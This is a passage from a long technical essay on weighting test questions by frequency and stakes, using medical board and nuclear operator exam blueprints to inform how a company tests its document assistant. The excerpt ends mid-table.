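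If the targets follow the cost table, an operation whose failure costs 4,000 times as much gets 4,000 times as many tests as its use alone would justify, so tests are in proportion to frequency times stakes. But two tests of hardware recovery are still very few. If both pass, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 78%.

Finally, in his StickyMinds article, Musa requires any outstanding high-severity failures to be resolved before release, even if the overall failure rate is well below its target.

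Extra tests can distort the average, though. Hardware recovery now makes up about 0.4% of the tests but only a millionth of use. If every test counts equally, the measured failure rate gives recovery about 4,000 times the weight it has in use.

### Oversampling with reweighting

The general solution is to keep the sampling rate separate from the scoring weight. Let p be a question's share of real use and q the rate at which testers sample it. (The earlier formula for expected loss used p for the chance of a wrong answer, which is e here.) If the result is s, the tester records s × p/q. A question that appears in the test ten times as often as in real use therefore counts for a tenth as much each time. The average of the recorded values is expected to be

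Σ(q × s × p/q) = Σ(p × s)

which is the frequency-weighted score. The sampling rates cancel out, so the tester can choose them freely, provided that no question in real use has a rate of zero.

The same method estimates the expected loss per question in real use. Each wrong answer counts as p × c/q, where c is the loss it causes, and each right answer counts as zero. The expected value of the average is then Σ(p × c × e).

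Although the sampling rates do not affect what the estimate is on average, they do affect how much it varies from one test to the next. Suppose a tester runs n tests and fixes the number for each type of question at n × q. If e is the chance that a question of that type gets a wrong answer, the variance of the estimated loss is

Σ((p × c)² × e × (1 − e) / (n × q))

The variance of the estimated loss is smallest when q is proportional to p × c × √(e × (1 − e)). The rule for estimating the score is the same but without c. Strigini and Littlewood mistakenly omit the square root from their rule for the score. They also make q rise with the price of running a test, when it should fall with the square root of that price. If expert marking makes one type of question four times as expensive to test, that type should get half as many tests as it otherwise would.

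For example, a store's assistant might answer two types of question. Common questions make up 99.9% of use, an error costs €10, and the assistant gets 5% of them wrong. Rare questions make up 0.1%, an error costs €10,000, and the assistant gets 20% wrong. The true score is 94.985%, and the true loss is about €2.50 per question, of which €2.00 comes from the rare type. The table shows the standard error, roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, for four ways of dividing 1,000 tests.

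| Common tests | Rare tests | Standard error of score | Standard error of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 1 | 0.69 points | €4.00 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.73 points | €0.41 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.97 points | €0.20 |
| 352 | 648 | 1.16 points | €0.20 |

The first row divides the tests in proportion to real use. This gives the best estimate of the score but a useless estimate of the loss, which is about €0.50 if the single rare test passes and about €10.50 if it fails. The last row divides them by the formula that minimises the variance of the estimated loss. An equal split does almost as well, so the tester does not need to know the error rates precisely.

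The second row is probably the best choice for most organisations. Moving 99 tests to the rare type makes the estimate of the loss about ten times as precise and hardly affects the score. Suppose 45 of the 900 common questions and 20 of the 100 rare ones get wrong answers. The unweighted score is 93.5%. Reweighting the results to match real use counts each common error as 0.999/0.9 = 1.11 errors and each rare error as 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, for a total of 50.15 errors and a score of 94.985%. For the loss, each common error counts as €11.10 and each rare one as €100, for a total of €2,499.50, or about €2.50 per question.

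Weighting lets testers ask rare questions often without distorting the average. They also learn more about the rare questions. A curator who sees 20 failures in 100 tests can look for the documents responsible, while one failure in one test could be a fluke.

Strigini and Littlewood give a similar example. One class of inputs makes up 1% of use and fails a tenth of the time, and no other inputs fail. If 10 of 1,000 tests come from this class, there is a 35% chance of seeing no failures. With 100 such tests, there is a 90% chance of seeing between 6 and 15 failures, and dividing the number of failures by ten corrects for the extra tests.

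### Wrong and shifting profiles

Reweighting relies on the profile p, which may be wrong. Strigini and Littlewood warn that errors in the profile could in theory make the estimated reliability wrong by any amount. Musa writes in his StickyMinds article that newcomers often worry about estimating rates of use, but he reassures them that even a profile with errors is far better than none. In the example above, his reassurance holds for the score but not for the loss. If rare questions really made up 1% of use instead of 0.1%, the true score would be 94.85%, close to the estimated 94.985%, but the true loss would be €20.50 per question instead of €2.50.

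Strigini and Littlewood accept that a rough profile can help a team find and fix the faults that matter, but they want a much more accurate one for predicting very low failure rates. An inaccuracy too small to affect a claim of one failure in a thousand uses could invalidate a claim of one in a million.

Use also changes over time. Strigini and Littlewood point out that a new feature can alter how often people use the old ones, and that forecasts for information systems often fail because users find unforeseen uses for them. The most popular queries in Stenmark's intranet logs also changed, which suggests that a document store has the same problem.

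A tester who has kept the results for each type of question can correct for either problem without running new tests, by putting the new shares of use into the same formula. This doesn't work if the assistant's error rate within any type has changed, as it might if new employees phrase their questions differently. Strigini and Littlewood therefore recommend recording real use and comparing it with the profile used for the tests.

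Another objection is that typical use may not exist. Two people can use a word processor so differently that neither resembles the average user. Strigini and Littlewood answer that the profile needed depends on the purpose. An average profile is enough for a company that knows the cost of every failure and wants to estimate its total loss across all sites, but a regulator licensing one dangerous plant needs a profile of that plant. By the same reasoning, a company could use an average profile to estimate what its assistant's errors cost overall, but it should report results for the boiler house staff separately, because the average is a very poor guide to theirs.

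### Testing for rare conditions

Some testers want to write special tests for situations a program seldom meets, such as recovery from corrupted data, because they worry it will fail in them. Strigini and Littlewood agree that the code for these situations often gets little testing, but they do not think special tests always make a program more reliable. That depends on whether the tests are more likely than ordinary ones to find faults that cause many failures. Severe consequences are a separate reason to test a function more. For such functions, they advise setting a stricter reliability target and calculating the number of tests from it. For example, to show with 95% confidence that the assistant gets fewer than 1% of emergency questions wrong, a tester would need about 300 independent emergency questions, all answered correctly.

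They are more sceptical about extra tests for parts of a program that merely seem likely to fail. Research has shown that many common signs of risky code are misleading, and a wrong guess can make the estimate worse. This favours setting sampling rates by frequency times stakes, and including a guess about error rates only when earlier tests support it.

A tester cannot reweight tests that an expert picks by hand, because they have no known sampling rate. Strigini and Littlewood would leave them out of the reliability estimate, or count only the ones that fail, to keep the estimate cautious. Passing a safety officer's trick question can still be a condition for release, but the question should not enter the average.

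For some events there is too little material to sample. Strigini and Littlewood discuss a plant event that has happened only ten times. Even if the software handled all ten correctly, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be 26%. They would generate more cases by simulation or another method, and also run the ten real ones in case the artificial cases lack some essential feature of the real event. For the gas shutdown, an organisation could vary the location, the time of day and who is on duty, but not the procedure itself. Someone who knows the boiler house would therefore also need to check the document directly.

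## A medical board that combines frequency with risk of harm

The American Board of Family Medicine certifies family doctors in the United States, who must pass its examinations regularly to stay certified. Each examination follows a blueprint that lists the topics and the percentage of questions on each. This percentage works as the topic's scoring weight.

Like Musa's testers, the board has to combine how often something happens with how much harm a mistake would do. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, describe protecting the public as the most important purpose of such examinations, so harm matters especially here. But the board adds frequency and harm, whereas Musa in effect multiplied them, which can produce very different weights.

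### Seven blends of frequency and criticality

From 2006 to 2024, the blueprint divided the exam mainly by body system. Fourteen categories made up 90% of the questions, and the other 10% was split evenly between population-based care (such as epidemiology) and patient-based care (such as ethics). The shares for the body systems came largely from a national survey of visits to doctors in 2004.

In *Validating the Test Plan Specifications*, O'Neill, Peabody and colleagues (2019) checked whether these shares still matched practice and how they would change if the seriousness of each condition also counted. For frequency, they used the diagnosis codes that family doctors had recorded in the 2012 edition of the survey. The survey weights each visit to scale it up to the whole country, so they could estimate each code's share of all diagnoses.

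A panel of experts rated the seriousness of each code by answering the question "How critical is the diagnosis and treatment of this condition?" The possible answers, from lowest to highest, were minimally, moderately, somewhat and very, although many people would take "somewhat" to mean less than "moderately". A statistical model turned the answers into numbers and corrected for raters who were generally strict or lenient. The researchers then divided each code's number by the total to get its share of the total criticality.

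If F is a code's share of frequency and C its share of criticality, its weight in a blend is

w = (a × F + b × C) / (a + b)

The seven blends were frequency only, criticality only, and a-to-b ratios of 3:1, 2:1, 1:1, 1:2 and 1:3. Adding up the codes in each category gave that category's share of the exam. The table shows these shares, in percent, for frequency only, criticality only and the equal blend.

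| Category | Exam in use | Frequency only | Equal blend | Criticality only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular | 12 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 8.5 |
| Musculoskeletal | 12 | 14.6 | 15.1 | 15.6 |
| Respiratory | 13 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 6.7 |
| Psychogenic | 7 | 8.3 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Nonspecific | 9 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Endocrine | 8 | 6.9 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| Gastrointestinal | 7 | 5.9 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| Skin | 6 | 5.2 | 7.1 | 9.0 |
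| Neurologic | 3 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| Special sensory | 2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Patient-based care | 5 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Reproductive, female | 4 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Kidney and urinary | 3 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Blood and immune | 3 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Reproductive, male | 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Population-based care | 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Correlation with exam in use** | | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

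Between the two extremes, the share of cardiovascular questions halves, the neurologic share almost doubles, and the musculoskeletal share rises by one point. About 24% of all questions would move to another category. The other four blends lie on a straight line between the extremes, and their correlations with the exam fall steadily from 0.87 at 3:1 to 0.68 at 1:3.

O'Neill and colleagues concluded that the exam still represented family practice, though small adjustments might help it reflect criticality. The correlation of 0.90 supports this less than it seems to. They pointed out that it is unsurprising, because the exam's shares came from an earlier edition of the same survey. It shows that family doctors saw much the same mix of conditions in 2012 as in 2004, but not that frequency is the right weight. A high correlation can also hide sizeable differences. The board would have had to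 move about 13% of the questions to other categories to match the frequency-only shares, and about 26% to match the criticality-only shares.

### Why skin outweighs the heart

Under criticality alone, musculoskeletal conditions get the most questions, and skin conditions get more than heart and circulatory conditions (9.0% against 8.5%). This probably reflects the number of codes in each category rather than a belief among the panel that skin conditions are more dangerous than heart conditions. A category's criticality share is the sum over its codes, so it depends on how many codes there are as well as their average criticality. If every code were equally critical, a category's share would equal its share of the codes. Musculoskeletal conditions probably score so highly because the classification has many separate codes for bones and joints.

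The blends therefore mix frequency weighting with something close to equal weighting of codes. A category with many codes will often have a large share of both frequency and criticality, so the correlation of 0.65 between the two shares does not show that common conditions tend to be more serious.

The same thing can happen in a question set if someone splits one question about parental leave into ten narrower ones and gives each the original's stakes rating. The topic's total for stakes then grows tenfold. Multiplying each rating by the question's frequency avoids this, because each narrower question has about a tenth of the original frequency, so the sum of frequency times stakes stays the same.

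### The 2025 blueprint

The board replaced body systems with types of care in its next blueprint. Stelter, O'Neill and Newton (2025), in *Developing the New Family Medicine Certification Scale Blueprint*, explain that some of the old categories had too few questions to give doctors precise feedback on their weaknesses.

They condensed several thousand diagnosis codes from newer editions of the visit survey into about 180 topics. To find gaps, they compared this list with other sources, including the 500 most frequent diagnoses in a registry of primary care practices and a published list of 76 skills expected of new family doctors. After two discussions, each with six family doctors, they had 202 clinical activities, such as providing urgent care for acute chest pain. Each activity belongs to one of four domains: acute care, chronic care, emergencies and prevention.

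A fifth domain, Foundations of Care, covers subjects such as statistics and health law. Doctors can't say how often they "perform" these, so the board used its own judgement to give the domain 5% of the exam.

*Developing Content Domain Weights for the 2025 Family Medicine Certification Scale* (O'Neill, Stelter and Newton, 2025) describes how the other four domains got their shares. In June 2022, the researchers invited 2,000 doctors, drawn at random from 89,188, to rate all 202 activities. The survey took 60 to 90 minutes and paid $300. Of the 1,951 eligible doctors with a working email address, 937 completed it. The researchers removed ten who seemed to have answered carelessly, including one who had given 199 activities the same rating, which left 927 respondents.

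They checked only the harm ratings for carelessness. Doctors largely agree on which activities are dangerous, whether or not they perform them, but their practices vary so much that an unusual frequency rating may be honest.

Each doctor rated how often they expected to perform the activity, on a five-step scale from daily to rarely. They also rated the risk to the patient if a doctor misdiagnosed or mismanaged the condition, on a four-step scale from minimal to extreme. The frequencies are doctors' estimates, whereas the 2019 study used recorded visits. The survey had the advantages of covering only doctors certified by the board and asking about activities, which are closer than billing codes to what the exam tests.

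### From ratings to percentages

The researchers analysed each set of ratings with a Rasch model, which places raters and activities on a common scale. For each pair of neighbouring steps on the rating scale, the model assumes

ln(P_k / P_(k−1)) = b − d − t_k

where P_k is the chance that a rater chooses step k, b is the rater's tendency to give high ratings, d is how hard it is for the activity to get a high rating, and t_k is the difficulty of step k compared with the one below. A doctor who rates everything one step too high has a high b, which leaves the activities' positions relative to each other roughly unchanged. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds.

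The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, and about half the activities will usually be below it. Exams can't have a negative number of questions, so the researchers added a constant to make every value positive. If x is an activity's position, with higher values for more frequent or more harmful activities, and m is the constant, its weight in percent is

w = 100 × (x + m) / Σ(x + m)

They averaged each activity's frequency weight with its harm weight, then added up the averages in each of the four domains. They scaled the four totals to sum to 95% of the exam, since Foundations of Care took up the other 5%.

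The board then rounded the percentages to the nearest 5%. BoardVitals' *5 Free Family Medicine MOC Practice Questions*, a page from a company that sells practice questions, lists the result as 35% for acute care, 25% for chronic care, 20% for emergencies, 15% for prevention and 5% for foundations. AMBOSS's *2026 ABFM Exam Blueprint* gives the same figures.

### The sports medicine exam

The board also runs a sports medicine examination, and the exam's 2026 blueprint shows the effect of each step more clearly. In *Developing Content Weights for the 2026 Sports Medicine Blueprint*, Wang, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) applied the same method to 231 activities. They invited 800 doctors and received 332 usable replies. A committee voted to weight frequency and harm equally because its members could not judge either to be more important.

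The "activity count" column in the table gives every activity the same weight. Its percentages are recalculated here to total 95% of the exam, as the other columns do. The last column gives the percentages from *ABFM Sports Medicine Certification Exam Blueprint Updated* (2025), a notice from the American Board of Physical Medicine and Rehabilitation (ABPMR), which co-sponsors the exam.

| Domain | Activities | Activity count | Frequency | Harm | Average | Announced |
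|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 46 | 18.9% | 15.1% | 29.6% | 22.4% | 20% |
| Prevention | 27 | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% | 10.4% | 10% |
| Musculoskeletal conditions | 81 | 33.3% | 36.4% | 27.8% | 32.1% | 35% |
| Medical conditions | 77 | 31.7% | 31.1% | 29.3% | 30.2% | 30% |
| Foundations | – | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Weighting by harm gives emergencies nearly twice the share of the exam that weighting by frequency does. Harm also affects the average more, even though the two scales count equally in it. Compared with the activity count, the harm weights move 10.7% of the exam between domains, while the frequency weights move 4.4%. When two scales are averaged, the one whose weights vary more has more effect on the result.

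The two adjustments partly cancel out, so the average differs from the activity count by only 3.4% of the exam. Rounding then matters about as much as the survey. Wang and colleagues proposed 23% for emergencies and 32% for musculoskeletal conditions, but the announced figures are 20% and 35%. Rounding every average to the nearest 5% gives a total of 95%, so one domain has to gain 5 points. Emergencies were the closest to rounding up, at 22.4%, but musculoskeletal conditions got the points, and the notice doesn't explain why.

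Rounding each domain's share of the activities to the nearest 5% gives the announced percentages. The committee may have arrived at them another way, but counting activities without surveying any doctors would have produced the same blueprint. Whoever decides how finely to divide each domain into activities has more control over the exam than the doctors who rate the activities.

The mix of respondents may also have affected the result. The researchers paid family and emergency doctors $200 each but did not pay paediatricians or rehabilitation doctors. Rehabilitation doctors made up 16.3% of those eligible but 6.9% of respondents. If they treat a different mix of conditions from the other doctors, the frequency ratings will underrepresent their work.

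### How the added constant flattens the weights

Wang and colleagues published the frequency weights of all 231 activities. Promoting physical activity has the highest weight, 0.606%, and diagnosing fat embolism, a blockage of blood vessels by fat, has the lowest, 0.081%. Managing knee joint disorders has a weight of 0.583%, about twice the 0.300% for managing cardiac arrest. But a doctor who treats knee disorders every working day and a cardiac arrest once in four years treats knee disorders about 1,000 times as often.

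Wang and colleagues warn that the weights are relative and don't estimate how often an activity occurs. Their relative sizes also depend heavily on the constant, because adding the same amount to two numbers brings their ratio closer to 1. The table, which gives the constant in the same units as the published weights, shows how the ratio between knee disorders and cardiac arrest would change if the constant were different.

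| Change to the constant | Knee joint disorders | Cardiac arrest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by 1.00 | 1.583 | 1.300 | 1.2 |
| As published | 0.583 | 0.300 | 1.9 |
| Lowered by 0.08 | 0.503 | 0.220 | 2.3 |
| Lowered by 0.20 | 0.383 | 0.100 | 3.8 |
| Lowered by 0.29 | 0.293 | 0.010 | 29.3 |

Rescaling the weights to add up to 100% doesn't change these ratios. With a very large constant, every activity would have almost the same weight, and the blueprint would again reflect only the activity count.

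Hardly any sports doctor treats fat embolism, the least frequent activity, yet it can affect the weights of all the others because it limits how small the constant can be. Lowering the constant by more than 0.081 would give fat embolism a negative weight. The next lowest activity, lightning injuries, has a weight of 0.233, so removing fat embolism from the list would allow the constant to fall by another 0.15. Lowering the constant by 0.20 in total would reduce emergencies from 15.1% of the exam to about 12% under frequency weighting.

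Specialists in exam design have recognised the problem. *Obtaining Content Weights for Test Specifications From Job Analysis Task Surveys* (2012) uses an extended Rasch model to combine several rating scales into a single weight, and proposes a way to set the zero point.

Another solution is to use e^x as the weight for each position x. Adding a constant m to every position then multiplies every weight by e^m, which cancels out when the weights are divided by their total. But nobody knows how much more frequent an activity becomes with each logit. For a document store, a curator could work this out from a few questions with reliable counts in the query log.

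### Adding and multiplying

Adding frequency and harm gives a topic substantial weight if either is high, while multiplying them does so only if the product is high. Suppose an assistant answers three questions, with stakes measured in euros per wrong answer. The table shows each question's share of the total weight when a tester averages its share of frequency and its share of stakes, and when the tester multiplies its frequency by its stakes.

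| Question | Times a year | Stakes | Average of shares | Frequency times stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canteen opening hours | 1,000 | €1 | 45.4% | 4.8% |
| Customs code for a shipment | 100 | €100 | 5.0% | 47.6% |
| Evacuating the chemical store | 1 | €10,000 | 49.5% | 47.6% |

If the assistant gets every question wrong, customs codes account for almost half the loss, but the average gives them only a twentieth of the weight. They are neither the most frequent question nor the one with the highest stakes. The canteen question gets almost as much weight as the evacuation question, even though a wrong answer about the canteen does very little damage.

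The real blueprints are less extreme than this because a four-step rating scale compresses differences in harm, and the constant compresses them further. This prevents absurd results like the one for the canteen, but it also gives all activities similar weights.

Kane and colleagues described a multiplicative model for combining frequency and criticality in exam blueprints as early as 1989. But multiplying ratings is not the same as multiplying the quantities behind them. If frequency is scored from 1 (rarely) to 5 (daily) and harm from 1 (minimal) to 4 (extreme), the password question from the beginning gets 5 for frequency and 1 for harm. The gas leak question gets 4 for harm, but its frequency rating depends on the wording of the scale. O'Neill and colleagues label the second-lowest step "once a year", which would make the gas leak question a 2. Stelter and colleagues label the same step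 "few times per year", so a yearly event would probably get a 1.

| Method | Password | Gas leak | Gas leak's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, gas leak rated 2 | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Adding, gas leak rated 1 | 6 | 5 | 45% |
| Multiplying, gas leak rated 2 | 5 | 8 | 62% |
| Multiplying, gas leak rated 1 | 5 | 4 | 44% |
| Actual frequency times stakes | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 83% |

All four ratings-based methods give the gas leak question too little weight. With one wording of the scale, both adding and multiplying the ratings rank it below the password question. Multiplying helps only after converting the ratings into estimated frequencies and costs.

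A rare emergency has a count of zero in most years' logs. Adding frequency and risk of harm handles this better than multiplying them, because the sum still includes the risk. This is a practical reason to add when nobody can estimate the true rate.

A third method removes tasks rated below a minimum, as examiners of nuclear reactor operators do with importance ratings. Bergstrom and Stahl (1999), in *Rasch At Work*, describe a nursing examination for which 427 people rated tasks by frequency and criticality. Both scales spanned about 4 logits. Experts reviewed tasks that fell below −0.5 on either scale for possible removal. Without that review, the rule would drop a rare emergency however critical it was, so keeping it depends on the experts noticing it. A minimum on criticality alone would avoid this problem.

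### Rating steps as logarithms

The steps on the frequency scale differ greatly in size. Daily is about 250 times a year for someone who works weekdays, weekly is about 50, monthly is 12, and a few times a year may be 3. Each step down divides the frequency by 4 or 5, though the step down from monthly divides it by 12 if the fourth level is "once a year" instead. The rating therefore behaves roughly like the logarithm of frequency.

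Neither of the board's articles draws this conclusion, but it changes what the average means. If each step in harm also multiplies the cost by a constant factor, the harm rating is roughly the logarithm of stakes. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log f + log c = log(f × c)

Adding the two ratings is then closer to taking the logarithm of frequency times stakes than to adding frequency and stakes. It puts topics in roughly the same order as expected loss would, but makes their weights much more similar. The base-ten logarithm of frequency times stakes is 5.3 for the password question and 6.0 for the gas leak. Weights proportional to these logarithms give the gas leak 53% of the total, while weights proportional to the product itself give it 83%.

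Logarithmic weights also depend on the currency unit. With costs in thousands of euros, the logarithms are 2.3 and 3.0, and the gas leak's share rises to 57%. Changing the unit shifts every logarithm by a fixed amount, which is the same problem as the constant in the Rasch weights.

The order matches expected loss only if a step in harm and a step in frequency multiply the loss by the same factor. The labels "minimal", "moderate", "considerable" and "extreme" don't indicate how much worse each level is. If the levels ran from €10 to €1 million, as in the password and gas leak questions, each step would multiply the cost by about 46. One step in harm should then count about 2.4 times as much as a fivefold step in frequency.

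Averaging ratings over people also undervalues specialised work. Suppose one doctor in twenty performs an activity every working day and the others almost never do. On average, each doctor then performs it about 12.5 times a year, slightly more often than an activity that every doctor performs monthly. But on a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating of the first activity is 1.2 and that of the second is 3. If all staff in a company rated how often they needed each answer, questions from the boiler house or the tax department would be underrated in the same way, but counts from a query log don't have this bias.

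A company could keep the survey but calculate the weights differently. It could ask staff how many times a year they need each question answered and add up the totals. People who know the consequences of a wrong answer could then estimate its cost as a range in euros. Multiplying the two estimates gives the weight, with no constant to choose.

### Whether the weights are a policy decision

In 2019, O'Neill and colleagues concluded that the choice of weights is a policy decision. Data can show whether a choice is reasonable, but in their words "there is not an empirical solution to what the specifications should be". The right blend of frequency and risk depends on what the board wants the test to measure. They saw a conflict between covering the breadth of family medicine and concentrating on conditions that a doctor must get right the first time.

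This is true of the purpose, but less true of the formula. If the board decided that the exam's weights should reflect the harm that doctors' errors do to patients, the weights would be frequency times stakes, by the same reasoning as for expected loss. The board would not need to vote, as the sports medicine committee did, on whether frequency or harm is more important. Doubling either one doubles the expected harm, so neither needs a weight of its own. An equal average of the two can still serve as a rough approximation, and the board can use data to check how rough it is.

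The board would still have to make many judgements, such as how a missed cancer compares with a year of badly managed pain, and whether one disaster is worse than many small harms that add up to the same amount. Subjects like statistics and law have no frequency to measure. An exam also has purposes other than reducing errors, such as defining what a family doctor should know. O'Neill and colleagues note that a published list of topics can influence how doctors prepare, so a board may want to include a subject to make sure doctors study it.

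Measurement Research Associates, a testing consultancy, points out that different ways of analysing a profession can produce very similar blueprints, and that the quality of the experts' decisions may matter more than the method. The sports medicine exam is consistent with this, since the survey changed its percentages very little.

There is no evidence yet on whether adding harm ratings leads to safer doctors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated their weights against actual practice, which would be difficult because many other things affect how patients fare.

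Rough weights may also do less damage in a medical exam than in a test of documents. O'Neill and colleagues describe the family medicine scale as measuring a single ability across the population of doctors. If doctors who do well on chronic care also tend to do well on emergencies, moving a few percent of the questions from one to the other will change few results. Documents in a knowledge base have no such common ability, so a clear guide to resetting passwords is no evidence that the gas shutdown procedure is correct, or even exists. An organisation that borrows the board's method therefore needs to choose its weights more carefully than the board does, particularly for topics that depend on a single document.

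## Reactor operator exams that sample by safety importance

The family medicine board lets frequency determine half of each topic's weight, but frequency is a poor guide for nuclear reactor operators because the events they most need to handle correctly almost never happen. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses these operators, bases its exams on safety importance instead. It sets a minimum importance for topics in the written questions and reserves a fixed number of questions for emergencies. It also uses a simulator to test some tasks so important that good work elsewhere cannot make up for repeated failures on them.

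### Minimum ratings and reserved questions

Written exam questions start from catalogs of what operators must know and be able to do. *Knowledge and Abilities Catalog for Nuclear Power Plant Operators* (Tindell and Cushing, 2020) covers pressurised water reactors, and a second catalog covers boiling water reactors. Each item has an importance rating from 1 to 5, which can differ between operators and senior operators. The NRC revised the ratings for plant systems and emergencies in the latest boiling water catalog.

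The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, last revised in 2021, limits examiners to items rated 2.5 or higher, unless a plant's own priorities justify an exception. It also fixes the number of questions in each part of the exam. Operators answer 75 questions, and senior operators answer the same 75 plus 25 more.

| Part of the exam | Operators | Extra for senior operators |
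|---|---|---|
| Emergencies and abnormal events | 26 | 10 |
| Plant systems | 37 | 8 |
| General knowledge, such as radiation control | 6 | 7 |
| Theory | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | 75 | 25 |

Emergencies and abnormal events therefore make up 35% of the operators' exam and 36% of the senior operators' exam. The NRC chose these shares. If it allocated questions by use, as Musa did with his tests, these events would get almost none. When the NRC added the six theory questions in 2021, it removed one question on emergencies, one on plant systems and four on general knowledge to make room (*NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Training on Changes*, NRC, 2021).

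Within each part, examiners draw items at random, with numbered tokens or a computer. For emergencies, the draw has three steps:

1. Choose the topics, such as a plant fire. Every topic in a group must get one question before any gets a second.
2. For each topic, draw one of six categories, such as the reasons for the operators' actions.
3. Draw one item in that category from those rated 2.5 or higher.

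An item must meet a minimum rating to be eligible, but the rating doesn't weight the selection among eligible items. Within the same category, an eligible item rated 2.5 is as likely to come up as one rated 4.6.

Examiners draw topics before items, so splitting an item into ten narrower ones does not give its topic more questions. This avoids the problem in the family medicine study, where categories with many diagnosis codes gained weight. However, splitting a topic in two could still double its questions.

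The NRC draws the exam outline at random before anyone writes the questions. If an item is unsuitable, its replacement must also be drawn at random, and the examiners record the reason for the change. An organisation could use the same procedure to stop departments from choosing only questions that their documents already answer well. A new draw for each test would also make it harder for a curator, human or AI, to raise the score by maintaining only the documents behind a known list of questions.

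### From catalog to exam question

The catalog's emergencies include a station blackout, in which a plant loses alternating current from both the grid and its own generators. Most operators will experience one only in a simulator. An older NRC exam outline includes an item on the reasons for the steps in the emergency procedure for a blackout. The item is rated 4.6 and received one question.

Under the current rules, blackout is one of up to 23 topics that share 18 questions on an operator's exam at a pressurised water plant. If all 23 apply, blackout has a 78% chance of getting a question. The chance that it gets a question about reasons is a sixth of that, or 13%, and the chance that this particular item appears is lower still. Senior operators answer six more questions from the same group, which makes 24 questions for 23 topics, so blackout should come up at least once on their exam.

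A high rating therefore doesn't guarantee that an item will appear in a given exam. Candidates have to learn all the items because they don't know which ones the examiners will draw.

The question must then test the item it came from, and it may not. In a set of review comments, an NRC examiner rejected a question about a reactor that fails to shut down when it should. Only the correct option included a statement about restoring the plant's compressed air supply, so a candidate who knew that the air supply needed restoring could choose it without knowing anything else about the emergency. The examiner considered this acceptable for a question on plant systems but not for one on emergencies, and the answer options were changed so that more than one included the statement.

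Question sets for documents can have the same defect. If an assistant can answer a "gas leak" question from the general telephone list, the question uses some of the share reserved for emergencies without testing the shutdown procedure.

### Critical tasks in the simulator

Candidates also work as a crew in a simulated control room, usually for 60 to 90 minutes per scenario, while equipment fails. Some of their actions are critical tasks, which the NRC defines as tasks the crew must perform correctly to keep the plant and the public safe. One example is injecting a liquid that stops the nuclear reaction when the reactor has failed to shut down.

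A critical task must have a signal that prompts it, feedback that shows the crew the effect of acting or not acting, and a way to succeed. It also needs an objective limit that separates success from failure. "If pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump" lacks such a limit, because a candidate could wait until the pressure reached zero and still comply. Examiners can add critical tasks after the scenario if a candidate's mistake created a new danger. Candidates remain accountable for mistakes that a colleague corrected.

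Examiners grade operators on four competencies, such as following procedures and operating controls. Each competency has three factors with nearly equal weights, and each factor starts with 3 points. Examiners usually deduct 1 point for an ordinary error, 2 for a significant one and all 3 for a missed critical task, though deductions for communication are milder. To pass, a candidate normally needs a weighted average above 1.8 in every competency and no more than one missed critical task.

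The table applies these rules to an operator who makes no other mistakes and misses critical tasks outside communication.

| What goes wrong | Lowest competency grade | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One critical task missed | about 2.0 | Pass |
| The same, plus an ordinary error in another factor of that competency | about 1.7 | Fail |
| One critical task missed, and examiners could not observe another factor of that competency | 1.5 | Fail |
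| Two critical tasks missed, in different competencies | about 2.0 | Fail |

A candidate who misses one critical task can still pass, but has very little room for other errors in the same competency. A candidate who misses two fails, whatever the rest of the score. The candidate in the last row would pass on grades alone, but fails because of the limit of one missed critical task, which the NRC introduced only in the 2021 revision.

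If a single error had serious safety consequences, the examiner can also recommend failing a candidate who would otherwise pass, with written agreement from the NRC's operator licensing office. The examiner can recommend passing someone whose many errors had little or no effect on safety.

### Why weights cannot replace a floor

Averages are compensatory, meaning that success on one question makes up for failure on another. A floor is a minimum that applies whatever the average is. A test can combine the two by requiring the weighted score S to reach a pass mark T and every question on a mandatory list to be right:

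Pass if S ≥ T and s = 1 for every mandatory question

Suppose an assistant gets 199 of 200 questions right and misses only the one about the gas leak. Its unweighted average is 99.5%. For that miss to fail the assistant through weighting alone, the gas question would need more than 1 − T of the total weight, where T is the pass mark. With a pass mark of 80%, that is more than a fifth, so at most four questions could be weighted this heavily, and four would leave less than a fifth of the weight for all the others. The mandatory list can be longer than that without affecting the weights.

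Reserving a share of the questions for emergencies doesn't guarantee a minimum score on them either. With a pass mark of 80%, an operator could get 15 of the 75 written questions wrong and still pass. If all 15 were about emergencies, the operator would have answered only 42% of the emergency questions correctly.

The practical walkthrough, in which candidates carry out separate tasks, sets a minimum for one group of tasks as well as for the whole test. Operator candidates must complete at least 12 of 15 tasks, including at least two of the four administrative ones. Someone who completes all 11 system tasks and one administrative task reaches 80% but still fails. An organisation could set a similar minimum for each department, so that good answers about IT could not make up for too few correct answers about tax.

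The candidate must perform every critical step correctly to pass a walkthrough task, which is stricter than averaging scores across steps. This suits procedures, where nine correct steps may be worthless if the tenth is to open the wrong valve. Across tasks, however, the candidate can fail any three system tasks and still pass, regardless of how important those tasks are.

### How floors change who passes

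Dentistry provides some evidence on how much such rules matter. *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Domain Critical Errors in a Performance Assessment* (Davis-Becker and Buckendahl, 2011) analysed a year of practical licensing exams in the United States, with 284 candidates. Minor errors reduced a candidate's score, but a "domain critical" error, such as drilling so deep that the tooth needed a crown instead of a filling, meant automatic failure.

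In three of the four exams, both kinds of error were possible. The table shows why candidates failed.

| Exam | Attempts | Minor errors only | Critical errors only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amalgam filling | 275 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
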